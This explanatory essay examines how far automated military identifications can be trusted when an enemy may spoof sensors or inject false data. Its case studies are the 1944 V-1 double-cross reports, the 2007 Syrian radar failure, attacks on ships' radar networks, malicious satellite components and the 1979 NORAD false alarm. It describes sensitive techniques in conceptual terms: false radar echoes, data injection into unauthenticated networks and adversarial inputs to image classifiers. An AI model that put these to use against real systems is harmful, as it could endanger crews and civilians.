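# Spoofed sensors and intelligence feeds: when can an automated identification be trusted?

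## How machines identify targets, and what false input does to the result

Combat identification means establishing what an object is, and whose side it is on, before anyone decides whether to attack it. For most of history soldiers did this by eye. Radar and guided missiles extended combat well beyond the range at which the eye can distinguish targets, and armed forces now identify ships, aircraft, vehicles and people largely from radio broadcasts, radar echoes, images, network messages and the reports of human observers. Militaries call the collection and analysis of such data ISR, for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. An enemy can, at least in principle, falsify all of this data, which raises the question of how far a person or a machine can still rely on the resulting identification.

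Troops often misidentify targets without being deceived by an enemy. *Who Goes There* (1993), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, attributed 24 percent of American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War to friendly fire. It also included an Army breakdown of 58 earlier incidents, from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, in which troops fired directly on their own side. Poor coordination accounted for 45 percent, misidentified targets for 26 percent, and inexperience or unknown factors for the rest. The breakdown does not list enemy deception as a cause. A wrong identification therefore doesn't prove that anyone falsified the input, and an investigator has to establish deception separately.

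### From echo to firing decision

An air-defence battery's radar sends out pulses, and an approaching aircraft reflects some of the energy back to it, mixed with noise. The system counts any return above a set threshold as a detection and discards anything weaker. A detection establishes only that energy arrived as if from an object at a certain distance and bearing.

The system then links successive detections into a track, its running record of one object's position, movement and presumed identity. It predicts where the object should appear next, draws a region around that point (engineers call the region a gate) and looks for new detections inside it. There may be several. Le and Le (2025), in *SpoofTrackBench*, a simulated test of drone tracking by radar, compare two standard ways of choosing. One pairs detections with tracks so that the total distance between them is as small as possible.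 The other averages all the detections in the gate, weighting each by the probability β that it belongs to the track:

estimated position = β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + βₘzₘ

Here z₁ to zₘ are the detected positions. A false detection affects the track only if it falls inside the gate, where it shifts the average towards itself or, under the pairing method, can replace the genuine detection.

Sensor fusion then combines the track with whatever other sources have on the same aircraft into one estimate of what is where. In its report on combat identification, the Defense Science Board (1996), a panel that advises the Pentagon, explained that each source has some probability of being right, and that a person or a computer merges the sources into a statistical declaration of "friendly", "hostile", "neutral" or "don't know". The board already thought this merging was becoming too much for human minds and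 called for automated procedures.

Identifying a target means establishing what the object is and whose it is. The Office of Technology Assessment laid out the sequence for a gunner who sees a warm blob through a thermal sight. The gunner has to decide whether it is a rock or a vehicle, whether it has wheels or tracks, whether it is a tank or a personnel carrier, whether it is American-built or foreign, and, if foreign, whether it belongs to an ally or to the enemy. Automatic target recognition, software that assigns a detected object to a class such as "tank" or "truck", handles the early steps. It can establish whose the object is only where the two sides use different equipment. In the Gulf War their equipment overlapped, since Syrian allies had the same Soviet tanks as the Iraqis, and Iraq had the same French-made aircraft as France.

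Rules of engagement determine whether an identification is enough to justify firing. According to the Defense Science Board, American fighters in the Gulf War could fire only if three conditions were met: the target gave no friendly reply, there was a positive indication that it was hostile, and a source off the aircraft, such as a radar plane, agreed. Some aircraft did not take part in the air-to-air fighting because their equipment could not satisfy all three.

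The rules also determine how unidentified aircraft are treated. The Office of Technology Assessment explained that an unidentified aircraft approaching a US carrier in wartime is presumed hostile until something shows otherwise, because one attacker getting through could cripple the ship. Interceptors defending a wide area with several layers of defence start from the opposite presumption, that an unknown aircraft is possibly friendly. An enemy can exploit either presumption by suppressing evidence, without faking a complete identity. Under the first, it can bring fire on a friendly aircraft by suppressing the evidence that the aircraft is friendly, and under the second, it can protect its own attacking aircraft by suppressing the evidence that they are hostile.

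### Where false data can enter

The object may be a decoy, a physical object built to look like something else to a sensor. *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (Calatrava, Tang and Closas, 2025) lists three uses for decoys against radar: overwhelming a defence with targets, drawing an attack away from the real target, and provoking the defender into switching on equipment that reveals its position or capabilities. Every component of the system may work perfectly, because the radar measures a real echo from a real object and the observer then draws the wrong conclusion from it.

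Another way in is the signal. Spoofing means sending false data that the receiver takes for genuine, as when a transmitter returns an altered copy of a radar's own pulse and the radar computes a false distance or speed from it. Jamming drowns out a signal so that nothing useful arrives. (Radar engineers often use "deception jamming" for the former, which blurs a useful line. A jammed operator usually has some reason to know that the picture is bad.)

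False data can also enter after the sensor, through data injection, which means inserting false messages into the network that carries tracks and identities between units. The damage this could do depends on whether the shooter has an independent view of the target, and often it has none. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, a chapter of the same congressional report, noted that batteries of Patriot, the US Army's long-range air-defence missile, could not establish on their own that an aircraft was hostile and depended on higher headquarters to do so. The Defense Science Board described a Navy network that let a ship fire at a target its own sensors could not see. Authentication protects such links by proving that a message came from the claimed sender and that nobody altered it, but it does not protect against a genuine message from a radar that an enemy has already deceived.

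The stored reference data is a less obvious weak point. To recognise an aircraft by its radar return, a system needs a library of returns from dozens of types, each in several configurations and from every angle. The Office of Technology Assessment held that this library needs as much protection as encryption keys do. An enemy who could alter it would cause wrong matches without touching a sensor, and one who could only read it would still learn which features the software compares, and so which ones to imitate or suppress.

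Finally, some identifications come from human observers. When a forward observer radios back what a target is, the artillery accepts the information "as accurate without any ability to confirm" it, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. In the Second World War, misplaced artillery fire often came from an observer who located the target correctly relative to himself but misreported his own position. Those were honest mistakes, but an observer working for the enemy could have produced the same effect on purpose, and the gunners would have had no way to tell.

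Falsehoods that enter early become harder to spot later. Hart (2020), in *Vulnerabilities and Challenges of Integrating AI into Future Air Force Intelligence Systems*, argues that analysts are more exposed to false inputs the further they are from the source data. One reason, according to the philosopher David Danks in IEEE Spectrum, is that some sensors screen their data on board and pass on only the outliers, so the original image may no longer exist when somebody wants to check it. Neither writer offers measurements, but the mechanism is plain enough. An identity reaches a commander's screen as a symbol that looks the same whatever produced it. Several sources may also agree because the same deception misled them all.

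### Cooperative and non-cooperative identification

In cooperative identification, the object identifies itself, either in reply to a query or unprompted. Identification friend or foe (IFF) sends a radio query, and a friendly transponder replies with a valid code. Ships broadcast their identity and position over a system called AIS, and aircraft use one called ADS-B. Painted insignia are also a form of cooperative identification.

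These cooperative methods are cheap and work at long range, since it is easier to get information from an object whose crew wants to give it. However, the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that cooperative systems are "really just friend identifiers". A valid IFF reply is evidence of a friend, but silence might come from an enemy, a neutral, or a friend with a broken transponder.

They also tie identity to a signal, so anyone who can produce the signal can pass as its owner. In 1939 the US Navy mounted a set of rotating rods on a destroyer so that its radar echo pulsed in a recognisable way. The method worked, but an enemy could easily have copied it. Encrypted IFF codes are meant to prevent such impostors, which the Defense Science Board calls "false friends". Ordinary AIS and ADS-B broadcasts carry no comparable proof of who sent them.

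In non-cooperative identification, the observer infers what an object is from features it shows whether or not it cooperates. Radio and radar transmissions have characteristic frequencies and pulse shapes. The spinning blades inside a jet engine slightly shift the frequency of a radar echo, in a pattern that varies between engines. A radar with very short pulses can pick out separate reflecting surfaces along an aircraft and compare the resulting profile with a catalogue. These methods can supply positive evidence that an object is an enemy, which IFF cannot.

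None of these methods measures allegiance directly, though. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* points out that the engine method cannot distinguish a civilian Boeing 757 from a military C-17 transport, because both use the same engine. A Soviet Su-27 fighter seen head-on resembles an American F-14. The same chapter warns that an enemy who knew which characteristics the software relied on could try to change them. Some must be much easier to change than others, since a pilot can switch off a radio in a second but can do little about the engine's fan blades.

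Observers also infer an aircraft's identity from its history. If radar has tracked a fighter since it took off from an enemy airfield, few would dispute that it is an enemy fighter. But the inference holds only as long as the track is unbroken. The radar may lose the aircraft when it passes close to a friendly one or disappears behind a mountain, and when an echo reappears, nothing in it shows where that aircraft came from. Because the identity is attached to the track, anything that breaks the track or makes two tracks swap objects can leave a sound identification attached to the wrong aircraft.

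### False presence, false absence and false identity

A deception can make a system detect an object that does not exist, miss one that does, or mislabel a real one. Which of these is easiest to achieve depends on where in the identification chain the deceiver interferes.

Creating a false target for an instant is comparatively easy. Calatrava and colleagues explain that its echo only has to exceed the radar's detection threshold and does not have to be stronger than a real aircraft's. Keeping the target believable is harder, because it has to move along a plausible path from one sweep of the beam to the next, and against radars that measure speed its echoes must stay consistent over many pulses. Radars that build up an image over a long stretch of flight are harder still to deceive, though the survey cites several studies that report success. Crude false targets can still be useful in large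 numbers, because they clutter the display and slow the processing even if no operator mistakes any of them for an aircraft.

False absence can be hard to create because a real object keeps reflecting and emitting signals. Jamming can mask the echo, but it also alerts the operator that something is wrong. Stealth design reduces the echo, but it is expensive and has to begin years before the flight. Disappearing from a cooperative system takes no skill because the crew can simply turn off the transmitter. Deleting a record after the sensor has produced it could hide an object as completely as any disguise. Hart raises the possibility that manipulated input could make image-analysis software drop an object from a scene without the analyst's knowledge. Such an omission is harder to notice than a false presence because nothing on the screen arouses suspicion.

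When a deceiver gives a real object a false identity, most of the evidence is still true. The object is where the sensors place it and moves as a physical object would, so checking its position against another radar will confirm the track without revealing the false identity. The deceiver has to falsify only the identity. Copying a broadcast may be enough, or the deceiver may need to give a valid reply to an encrypted challenge, which is much harder.

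A false position combines the other deceptions, since the object appears to be missing from its true location and present at another. Le and Le simulate a version in which the reported position starts at the true one and drifts away at a constant rate. If the drift is slow enough, each new detection still falls inside the gate, the region where the tracker expects it based on earlier detections, so the track doesn't look broken at any single step.

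### What deception does to the probabilities

How much should an identification change anyone's mind? Bayes' rule gives the answer, and an invented example shows how it works. Suppose that one object in ten in some area is hostile. A classifier flags 95 percent of the hostile objects, and by mistake 2 percent of the others. Then

P(hostile | flagged) = (0.95 × 0.10) ÷ (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90) = 0.095 ÷ 0.113 ≈ 0.84.

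If 100 of 1,000 objects are hostile, and a classifier flags 95 of them along with 18 of the 900 harmless objects, then 95 of its 113 flags are right, or 84 percent. This is already lower than the 95 percent that a manufacturer might advertise, because harmless objects outnumber hostile ones nine to one, and even a 2 percent error rate among them produces 18 false flags.

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is how many times more probable a report is if the claim is true than if it is false, which here is 0.95 ÷ 0.02, or 47.5. Multiplying the odds before the report by this ratio gives the odds after it, so odds of 1 to 9 become about 5.3 to 1, which is the same 84 percent.

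Suppose an enemy now disguises a tenth of the 900 non-hostile objects as hostile, perhaps to get the other side to waste missiles or fire on civilians, and the disguise works nine times in ten. The classifier flags 81 of the 90 disguised objects and, as before, about 16 of the other 810. The false alarm rate rises from 2 percent to 10.8 percent, and the likelihood ratio falls from 47.5 to 8.8. Only 95 of about 192 flags are now correct, so the probability that a flagged object is hostile falls to 49 percent. If half as many objects were disguised, it would be 62 percent.

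The classifier is unchanged. It still flags 95 percent of hostile objects and 2 percent of undisguised harmless ones, so rerunning the original acceptance test would reveal no fault. But the likelihood ratio depends on both the software and the kinds of harmless object it encounters, and the enemy can now influence that mix.

The operators might notice that flags have risen from 113 to 192. But if they still believe the tested error rates, the natural explanation is that more enemies have arrived. At those rates, 192 flags in 1,000 objects imply that about 18.5 percent of the objects are hostile, nearly twice the true share, and by Bayes' rule each flag is then 92 percent likely to be correct. The operators would become more confident in the flags after doing the arithmetic correctly, even though half the flags are false.

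Accuracy measured without an adversary does not carry over to use against one. Le and Le observe that most radar trackers are tested in clean conditions, perhaps with noise or clutter but without deliberate false detections. Unlike noise, an opponent's false inputs are chosen to make the system fail. Danks makes the same point about image classifiers, which can make absurd errors when an input is changed in small, carefully calculated ways. He writes that such inputs would hardly ever arise by chance, but military adversaries have the time, ability and control over the environment to construct them. He adds that these particular tricks rarely fool people, who can catch them if they see the input. Human review is therefore some help against software attacks, but less against decoys, which can be built to fool people as well.

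Testing against deception helps, but a trial measures the error rate only for the kind and proportion of decoys used, and the enemy can change both afterwards. Users can still calculate how much deception would make a flag useless for their purpose. In the example, disguising just under a tenth of the harmless objects makes a flagged object as likely to be harmless as to be a real target.

### Trust as warranted reliance

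Trusting an identification here means relying on it as far as the evidence warrants. People's confidence can stop matching the evidence without anyone noticing. Hart describes how this might happen with a sensor that flags unusual objects for an analyst to review. The analyst reports an anomaly, a commander orders a strike, and the sequence repeats over the course of an operation. Gradually everyone comes to treat the anomaly detector as a threat detector, though its performance has not changed. Hart presents this as plausible but has no data on how often it occurs.

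The Office of Technology Assessment described how a shooter who feels safe will wait for near certainty, while one who expects to die within seconds will fire on an ambiguous target. The danger may be a good reason to act on weaker evidence, but it does not make the evidence stronger, and a shooter under attack can easily confuse the need to act with the strength of the evidence.

Whether an identification is warranted also depends on what people learn later. A credible report of decoys in the area can undercut an identification that was reasonable an hour earlier, even if the object is not a decoy. Philosophers call such information a defeater. How much evidence is enough depends on the intended action, even apart from the legal duty to verify a target before attacking it. A 49 percent chance that an object is hostile is ample reason to send a drone for a closer look, but firing at that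 probability would mean that about half the objects hit were the wrong ones.

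## False agent reports on V-1 impacts, 1944

The V-1 flying bomb was a small pilotless jet aircraft, launched from ramps in northern France to carry an explosive warhead to London. Launch crews set its course and range beforehand and could not steer it afterwards. The first four crossed the Channel early on 13 June 1944, a week after D-Day, and overnight on 15 June the German air force launched 244 against London, according to *The Worsted Manufacturer, Roderick Hill and 'the most courageous decision'*, an article in a Royal Air Force journal. V-1s eventually killed more than 6,000 people in Britain.

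V-1 crews could correct their aim only by learning where earlier bombs had landed. The guidance was so crude that the Germans did not really know whether they were overshooting London or falling short, according to telescoper.blog's *Doodlebug Summer* (2014). Photographing the city from the air had become very difficult, so they asked their agents in Britain. British intelligence controlled those agents and wrote their answers.

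### How the agents earned German trust

During the war, MI5, the British security service, caught German spies and persuaded some of them to keep reporting under its direction. The Twenty Committee, chaired by the Oxford historian John Masterman, approved what they sent, which was a mixture of truth and invention. Masterman (1972) claimed in *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, a report he wrote in 1945 with access to the files, that the British themselves had run German espionage in their country for most of the war.

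The British could check their success by reading German messages, but the Germans had no comparable view of the British side. By July 1942, the British were convinced that they controlled the whole network, mainly because of decoded German intelligence reports, according to HistoryNet. By 1943, Germany depended almost wholly on double agents for news from Britain, according to a catalogue summary of Howard's *Strategic Deception in the Second World War*, part of the British official history.

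The agents then helped persuade Germany that the main Allied landing in 1944 would come at the Pas-de-Calais rather than in Normandy. Masterman found that this deception had not compromised a single agent, and that the Germans thought more highly of the leading ones after the landings. The most trusted was Garbo, a Spaniard who claimed to run a large network of sub-agents. The German intelligence station in Madrid applied for an Iron Cross for him on 17 June, four days after the first V-1s arrived.

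MI5 built these reputations deliberately. It took on one minor agent, Shepherd, only to improve German confidence in the man who had recruited him, a talent-spotter in Spain who secretly worked for the British. It also worked hard to keep an established agent, Rover, on the air. Rover was a Polish sailor whom the Germans had trained in Morse code. They did not reply when he first wrote to them, and MI5 sent him back to the Polish navy. When the Germans later started calling, a British operator who knew his habits answered as Rover. That operator fell ill and died, and a second one learned to imitate the first. To explain the silence and any change in keying style, the new "Rover" reported that a lorry had knocked him down and dislocated his collarbone. By then his messages mattered to the deception about flying bombs and rockets, and as far as Masterman could tell, the Germans suspected nothing.

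### True places, false times

Accounts differ on what the agents reported about the V-1s. *The Double-Cross*, a local-history page from Flying Bombs and Rockets, says they lied, reporting hits on central London as overshoots and bombs that fell short in the countryside as direct hits. Both lies would encourage the Germans to shorten the range. But a lie about a bomb that had struck a well-known building could expose the agent. In telescoper.blog's account, Garbo therefore sent true reports, but only of bombs that landed north-west of London. Each report would pass a check, and the Germans would still conclude that they were firing too far.

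R. V. Jones, the physicist in charge of scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, described a subtler method in his memoir *Most Secret War* (1978). The agents would report the true location of a bomb that had flown far, but pair it with the time when a different bomb had fallen short.

Suppose one bomb lands in Dulwich, south of the centre, at 10:00, and another in Hampstead, to the north-west, at 10:40. The agent reports an explosion in Hampstead at 10:00. The launch crew knows when each bomb left and roughly how long the flight takes, so it matches the report to the first bomb and concludes that this bomb flew some 13 kilometres further than it did. An investigator would find a crater in Hampstead and a launch log entry for a bomb due at 10:00. The reported place and time are both real, but they come from different impacts. Similarly, two radar tracks can swap objects while each still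 follows a real aircraft.

These methods are compatible, since several agents reported over many weeks. The Daily Omnivore's *Double Cross System* (2011) states that around 22 June the agents placed only one impact in seven south of the Thames, when three in four had actually fallen there. If that means seven individual reports, a random sample of accurate reports would contain at most one southern impact only about once in 750 times. The Germans could notice this bias only if they had some independent knowledge of where the bombs were landing.

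### The transmitters

Some V-1s carried radio transmitters, and German stations could take bearings on the signal and plot where it stopped. Jones recounted that these plots showed the bombs falling short, but that the German staff preferred the agents' reports, which contradicted the plots. The Daily Omnivore gives the same account. Because it is a British story about a German decision, it is weaker evidence than the German messages praising Garbo. Telescoper.blog concludes nearly the opposite, that the British had to keep Garbo's reports truthful because the Germans already knew where the bombs with transmitters had landed. The sources disagree about how much the Germans relied on these plots.

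If Jones was right, the staff's choice was less foolish than it looks. A bearing one degree out, taken from 150 kilometres away, misplaces a bomb by about 2.6 kilometres. Random errors would scatter the plots in all directions and could not by themselves make most bombs appear to fall short, but a badly aligned station might shift all the plots the same way. The agents, by contrast, had served for years.

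Invented figures can show how far that reasoning goes. Suppose the staff began with a 5 percent suspicion that the British controlled the agents and, separately, a 20 percent suspicion that the direction finders had a systematic fault. A large disagreement has a 1 percent chance of arising if both sources are sound and a 50 percent chance otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the disagreement raises the probability of faulty direction finders to 78 percent and the probability of controlled agents to 20 percent. Faulty direction finders were still the more likely explanation, but the probability that the agents were controlled had quadrupled, so the staff should not have treated the disagreement as evidence about the direction finders alone.

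The staff could also have tested the equipment independently of the agents, for example by taking bearings on a transmitter at a known location. Instead, they judged it by whether its readings agreed with the agents' reports. This made the error impossible to correct, because any reading that might have exposed the agents would have counted as a malfunction.

The British had handled a similar conflict between reports better in 1941, as Jones told the Royal Air Force Historical Society (1987). Bomber crews believed they were hitting their targets, and senior officers believed them. Then an agent in Czechoslovakia reported that on a night when crews claimed to have bombed the Skoda works at Pilsen, no bombs had fallen within many miles of the town. The government's scientific adviser, Frederick Lindemann, pressed for each bomber to photograph the ground by flashlight, rather than choosing between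 the crews and the agent. The inquiry, which the crews resented as a slur on their courage, found that on average only a fifth of the bombs had fallen within five miles of the target.

### What a good record can prove

The agents' record did rule out one worry. Paid spies sometimes invent reports, and a fabricator is usually wrong when somebody checks. Suppose that a genuine spy gets 80 percent of checkable facts right, a fabricator gets 30 percent, and the agent in question has been right eight times out of ten. The likelihood ratio in favour of a genuine spy over a fabricator is

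(0.8⁸ × 0.2²) ÷ (0.3⁸ × 0.7²) ≈ 209.

That is strong evidence. But a controlled agent is right as often as the controllers choose. If they also choose 80 percent, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal, so the ratio is 1. The record then can't help distinguish a genuine agent from a controlled one, and a hundred more reports of the same quality would leave the ratio at 1.

The German staff thus treated the agents' past reports as independent support for the new ones, although the British had composed both. The agents' length of service misled the Germans in the same way. Masterman argued for keeping the old agents after D-Day partly because the Germans would trust them more than newcomers, but the British decided which agents lasted that long. Agreement among several agents was not independent confirmation either, because one committee approved all their messages, making it what would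 be called a common cause in sensor terms.

Suspicion alone would not have solved the problem, since genuine reports can also look too good to be true. The CIA's *Scientific Intelligence*, a reminiscence apparently by Jones, describes a report that reached the British early in the war with news of two types of German radar, large rockets and a research station at Peenemünde. Many people thought the Germans had planted it, believing that no single person could have known so much. The weapons then appeared one after another, and this, rather than the source's reputation, showed that the report was largely correct.

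### The disputed effect on aim and casualties

Norman Holmes Pearson, an American intelligence officer who had worked with such cases, wrote in a foreword to Masterman's book that the double-cross system had saved "hundreds and thousands of lives". Masterman thought the V-weapon deception was successful enough to have justified a much larger organisation than his. Both men were assessing an operation in which they or their colleagues had taken part, and neither based his judgement on a comparison of where bombs fell with and without the false reports.

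The effect of the agents' false reports is difficult to isolate. Three-quarters of the impacts were already south of the Thames around 22 June, only a week after the heavy bombardment began. The agents had hardly had time to produce that pattern, so it probably came from the weapon or its settings. If so, the agents' contribution was to stop the Germans from lengthening the range, and its size depends on how quickly the Germans would otherwise have found and corrected the mistake. *Flying Bombs and Rockets* makes the stronger claim that the Germans recalibrated in response to the reports. The defences also changed that summer, when the RAF's Roderick Hill reorganised the guns and fighters, and any fall in the number of bombs reaching central London may owe more to that than to the agents.

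### The objection in government

The deception reduced the danger to central London but maintained or increased it in the southern suburbs. Herbert Morrison, the Home Secretary, objected that the government had no right to decide that one person should die so that another might live. People in the southern suburbs had not agreed to the risk, and nobody could warn them without revealing the deception.

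According to The Daily Omnivore, the Germans received a false report of considerable damage in Southampton, and after bombs launched on 7 July missed their target, Lindemann recommended that the agents report "heavy losses" there. He expected this to save hundreds of Londoners a week, though a few people in the ports would die.

One answer to Morrison was that the same bomb would kill fewer people in a thinly populated suburb than in the crowded centre. Another was that the government had no neutral course open to it. The Germans were asking for this information: Zigzag, a double agent whom they parachuted into Cambridgeshire at the end of June, had orders to report on flying-bomb damage. Accurate answers would have helped them hit the centre, and silence would have cast doubt on agents whom the Allies still needed. This does not meet Morrison's point about consent, though it does show that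 stopping the false reports would also have been a decision about who was to be in danger. (Legal responsibility for a redirected attack is a separate question.)

Jones recalled that ministers ruled against the deception and that he carried on because nobody gave him the order in writing. Other accounts credit a senior official with letting the reports continue until Churchill approved them. The moral dispute also depends on how much the reports affected the aim. If they barely affected it, they moved little harm from one district to another and saved few lives.

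### Reports from civilians in Ukraine

Armed forces still want people on the ground to report where their weapons land. In October 2026 Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation warned that Russia was expanding a network of automated accounts on the messaging service Telegram that offer civilians money for pictures of damage from Russian drone strikes. UNN's *The enemy is expanding its network of Telegram bots to collect information* reports the center's view that such pictures help Russia adjust later attacks. The warning concerns genuine pictures and is not evidence that anyone has misled the Russians with false ones.

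Ukraine collects reports on Russian forces through a chatbot, eVorog. It received more than 628,000 in two and a half years, according to the government count in UNN's *Ukrainians sent 628+ thousand messages via eVorog chatbot*. Users have to log in through Diia, the state's official app. *Уничтоженные танки, самолеты, тысячи оккупантов*, from the broadcaster 24 Канал, says the login keeps the information reliable and prevents abuse by the enemy, and it reports no case of false submissions.

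This kind of login authenticates the account, as the codes and the familiar touch on the Morse key seemed to authenticate Rover, but it cannot show that the user is acting freely. 24 Канал notes that Russian forces in the occupied areas inspect people's phones. Those forces could in principle make someone send a false report from a valid account. One user has sent 347 reports over three years, and an account with that history would be more useful to a captor than a new one.

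## False data inside a radar network: Syria, 2007

Like the German staff in 1944, an air-defence commander watching a screen relies on reports from a distance. An enemy inside the network could fabricate those reports. The best-known claim that an air force has done this concerns an Israeli raid on Syria in 2007.

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft bombed a large building at Dayr az-Zawr, on the Euphrates in eastern Syria. The International Atomic Energy Agency later concluded that it was "very likely" a nuclear reactor, while Syria's president called it an unused military installation, according to CCDCOE's *Operation Orchard/Outside the Box (2007)*, an entry in a legal reference work from a NATO-accredited cyber-defence centre. The attackers flew F-15s and F-16s, which are not stealth aircraft. The trade publication Airforce Technology noted that many regarded Syria's air defences as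 the densest in the region, yet the defences apparently neither detected nor engaged the aircraft.

### Competing explanations

*Why Syria's Air Defenses Failed to Detect Israelis* (Fulghum, 2007) appeared on a blog of the magazine Aviation Week on 3 October. Five days later, ABC News ran the magazine's article as *Israel used electronic attack in air strike against Syrian mystery target* (2007). The article cited unnamed people in the US aerospace industry and retired military officials, who indicated that Israel had used a technology "like" Suter, an American system for attacking enemy networks from the air. Users of such a system could reportedly enter an enemy's communications and see what its sensors detected. They could also take over as administrators and turn the sensors away from approaching aircraft, or send in false targets and misleading messages.

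All of this describes what the American system could do. Nobody in the article describes a false target on a Syrian screen, and the article concedes that it is not known which methods Israel combined. When the magazine published its sources' explanation of the method, it also had the wrong location for the target. Citing Syria's president, it placed the bombed building at Tall al-Abyad on the Turkish border, but later reports put the building at Dayr az-Zawr and a radar site at Tall al-Abyad.

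False targets also don't fit the result well. Israel needed Syrian operators to see nothing unusual, and extra aircraft on their screens would have alerted them, unless the false targets drew their attention elsewhere. Turning a radar away would have been more useful, but that is not data injection, because the radar would then send true data about an empty part of the sky.

In November, Fulghum, Wall and Butler (2007) published a second account, *Israel Shows Electronic Prowess*, which reported that the United States had monitored electronic emissions from Syria during the raid. *Israel's Cyber Shot at Syria* (2007), which quotes their article, describes a strike on a single radar site near the Turkish border, apparently using electronic attack and precision bombs. US intelligence sources said the entire Syrian radar system "went off the air" almost immediately afterwards, for a period that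 included the raid.

If the phrase is accurate, it is some evidence against the story of a false picture. A radar that is off the air sends out no pulses, and a listener outside the country can notice this. Radars fed false data would keep transmitting as usual, so silence across a whole country suggests a shutdown. An intruder could have ordered one through the network, but Syrian crews might also have switched off their radars for fear of missiles that home in on them, or the bombs might have hit something the other sites depended on. The analysts in Ynetnews' *IAF strike in Syria also targeted radar station* did not believe that Israel had shut down any part of the electrical grid, but they did contend that it had penetrated the network, both by electronic attack from the air and through links between computers.

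Conventional jamming, the least exotic possibility, could have blinded the border site for the few minutes that mattered, even if the operators knew something was wrong. But it would not explain why radars elsewhere stopped transmitting. In 2010 an Israeli electronic-warfare commander said his squadron aimed "to disrupt and neutralize the enemy's systems", according to UPI. That could describe jamming, injection or a forced shutdown.

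Most of the detail in the published accounts seems to come from Aviation Week and its anonymous sources, so the accounts corroborate each other less than their number suggests. CBS News repeated the magazine's Suter claim. Airforce Technology based its version on the magazine's reporting, and CCDCOE cites both. The story also changed slightly in the retelling. Fulghum and colleagues reported that the Americans gave some advice before the strike, while Airforce Technology said they also advised during it.

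Israel officially claimed responsibility for the raid on 21 March 2018, so the raid is not in dispute. The evidence for an attack on the radar site is moderate. The sources named a place and a means and said that the United States had been monitoring Syria at the time, but they are not available for questioning. Jamming at that site is plausible, and "electronic attack" commonly includes it, but the reports do not identify the technique. The evidence for false data inside the network is weak. It consists of an American capability, a supposed Israeli equivalent and an inference that Israel used it. The raid's success doesn't show which explanation is right, because the aircraft would have arrived unseen under any of them, and more than one could be true.

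Israel acknowledged in 2018 that it had carried out the raid, but that did not establish the method. Pinchas Buchris of the Israeli defence ministry had earlier refused to explain it, telling reporters that "any such capabilities are top secret", according to Airforce Technology. The best evidence would be a recording of what the Syrian screens showed that night, alongside what the antennas received, but none of these accounts mentions one.

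### Why testing the radar reveals nothing

False echoes sent from outside the network cause the radar to produce false measurements. Data injection instead alters correct measurements on their way to the display, so the operator sees a plausible picture that the radar did not produce.

A technician would find the transmitter at full power and the receiver normally sensitive. A test flight past the site might not reveal the fault either, because an intruder who altered only selected objects would leave the test aircraft on the screen. To find the fault, someone has to compare the antenna's output with the screen for the same object at the same moment.

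Published work on ships shows that this kind of attack is feasible. On many modern ships, the radar antenna sends its picture to the bridge over a computer network. Longo, Russo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Attacking (and defending) the Maritime Radar System* that the standard message formats on these networks include no authentication, and that any connected device can listen and add messages. The format for radar pictures comes from Eurocontrol, the European air-traffic organisation. An earlier study they cite examined a related Eurocontrol format, used between air-traffic control centres, and showed how an intruder could insert aircraft, delete them and alter their tracks. They also cite a report that a consulting company broke into a ship's network from the internet in late 2017 and deleted targets from its radar display.

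The easiest attack on such a network corrupts the radar picture. The crew sees a malfunction, and the ship may have to return to port. Longo and colleagues designed malicious software that changes chosen details of the picture in real time and generates matching data for the other instruments on the bridge, so a navigator who compared the instruments would find that they agreed. Looking out of the window would still be an independent check, at least in clear weather.

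The ship's tracking rules can also provide a clue. The plotting software starts tracking an object once it has appeared in five of ten sweeps, and marks it as lost after nine consecutive sweeps without an echo. A "lost target" symbol should therefore appear if another ship vanished from the data after tracking began, but not if that ship was never in the data, which would leave nothing to investigate.

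In a simulated environment, Longo and colleagues found the attacks rather easy to carry out and hard to detect. The attack software needed little processing power, memory or network capacity. They also built a detector that looks for anomalies in the radar feed and requires no change to the ship's equipment, and they report that it worked. But the same team wrote both the attacks and the detector, and an opponent who had studied the detector might be better able to evade it.

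These results support only part of the claim about Syria. They show that someone inside a network that accepts messages without checking them can alter the radar picture even when the antenna works properly, but not that an aircraft can get into the network by radio. Ships' navigation networks are typically offline, so the Genoa team expected an attacker to plant the software during maintenance or an upgrade. The accounts of the raid also leave out whether or how Syria's military network checked its messages.

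### False reports from a trusted component

An operator may also buy and install the source of the false data. In *SpyChain*, Vanlyssel, Sobrados and colleagues (2025) explored this with a NASA simulator for small satellites. A satellite sends its controllers telemetry, a stream of readings about its condition. On board, each component's software publishes messages on a shared channel, and the flight software they tested does not check who sent them.

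The team wrote malicious applications that posed as ordinary parts from an outside supplier. The applications passed integration and testing in all five scenarios. They did only their expected work until a timer ran out or navigation data indicated that the satellite had reached orbit, so even thorough ground tests could not show how they would behave in flight.

The study mostly concerned stealing telemetry, but the malicious components could also send false reports. One false message reported a pressure drop in a propellant line and recommended disabling the thrusters. At the ground station, every packet appeared to come from the satellite's radio, with no record of which component had produced it, so the false messages looked like genuine ones.

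It is less clear whether controllers would have acted on the messages. Vanlyssel and colleagues write that such messages could mislead operators, but they infer this from how the messages looked at the ground station. One of the printed examples carries the label "attack agent", which a real attacker would presumably have changed. Only one of the five scenarios was fully stealthy by the study's own standard. In that scenario, two malicious parts coordinated through a hidden file instead of the shared channel, which controllers can see.

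The study recommends authentication and access control on the shared channel. These could stop a camera from sending thruster readings, but they could not stop a malicious thruster unit from sending false readings about itself.

### Simulated missiles on live displays, 1979

On 9 November 1979, the screens at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that warns of attack on North America, showed a mass missile raid. The same information appeared at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American nuclear bombers, and at the Pentagon's command centre. Data from a test scenario had got into the live warning computers without any enemy interference, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by Congress's auditors.

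How the data got there remains uncertain. Newspapers reported at the time that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats that account. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, calls the account a distortion. Software that simulated a Soviet attack was testing the computers, and its output somehow reached the regular display. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote after four months of investigation that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

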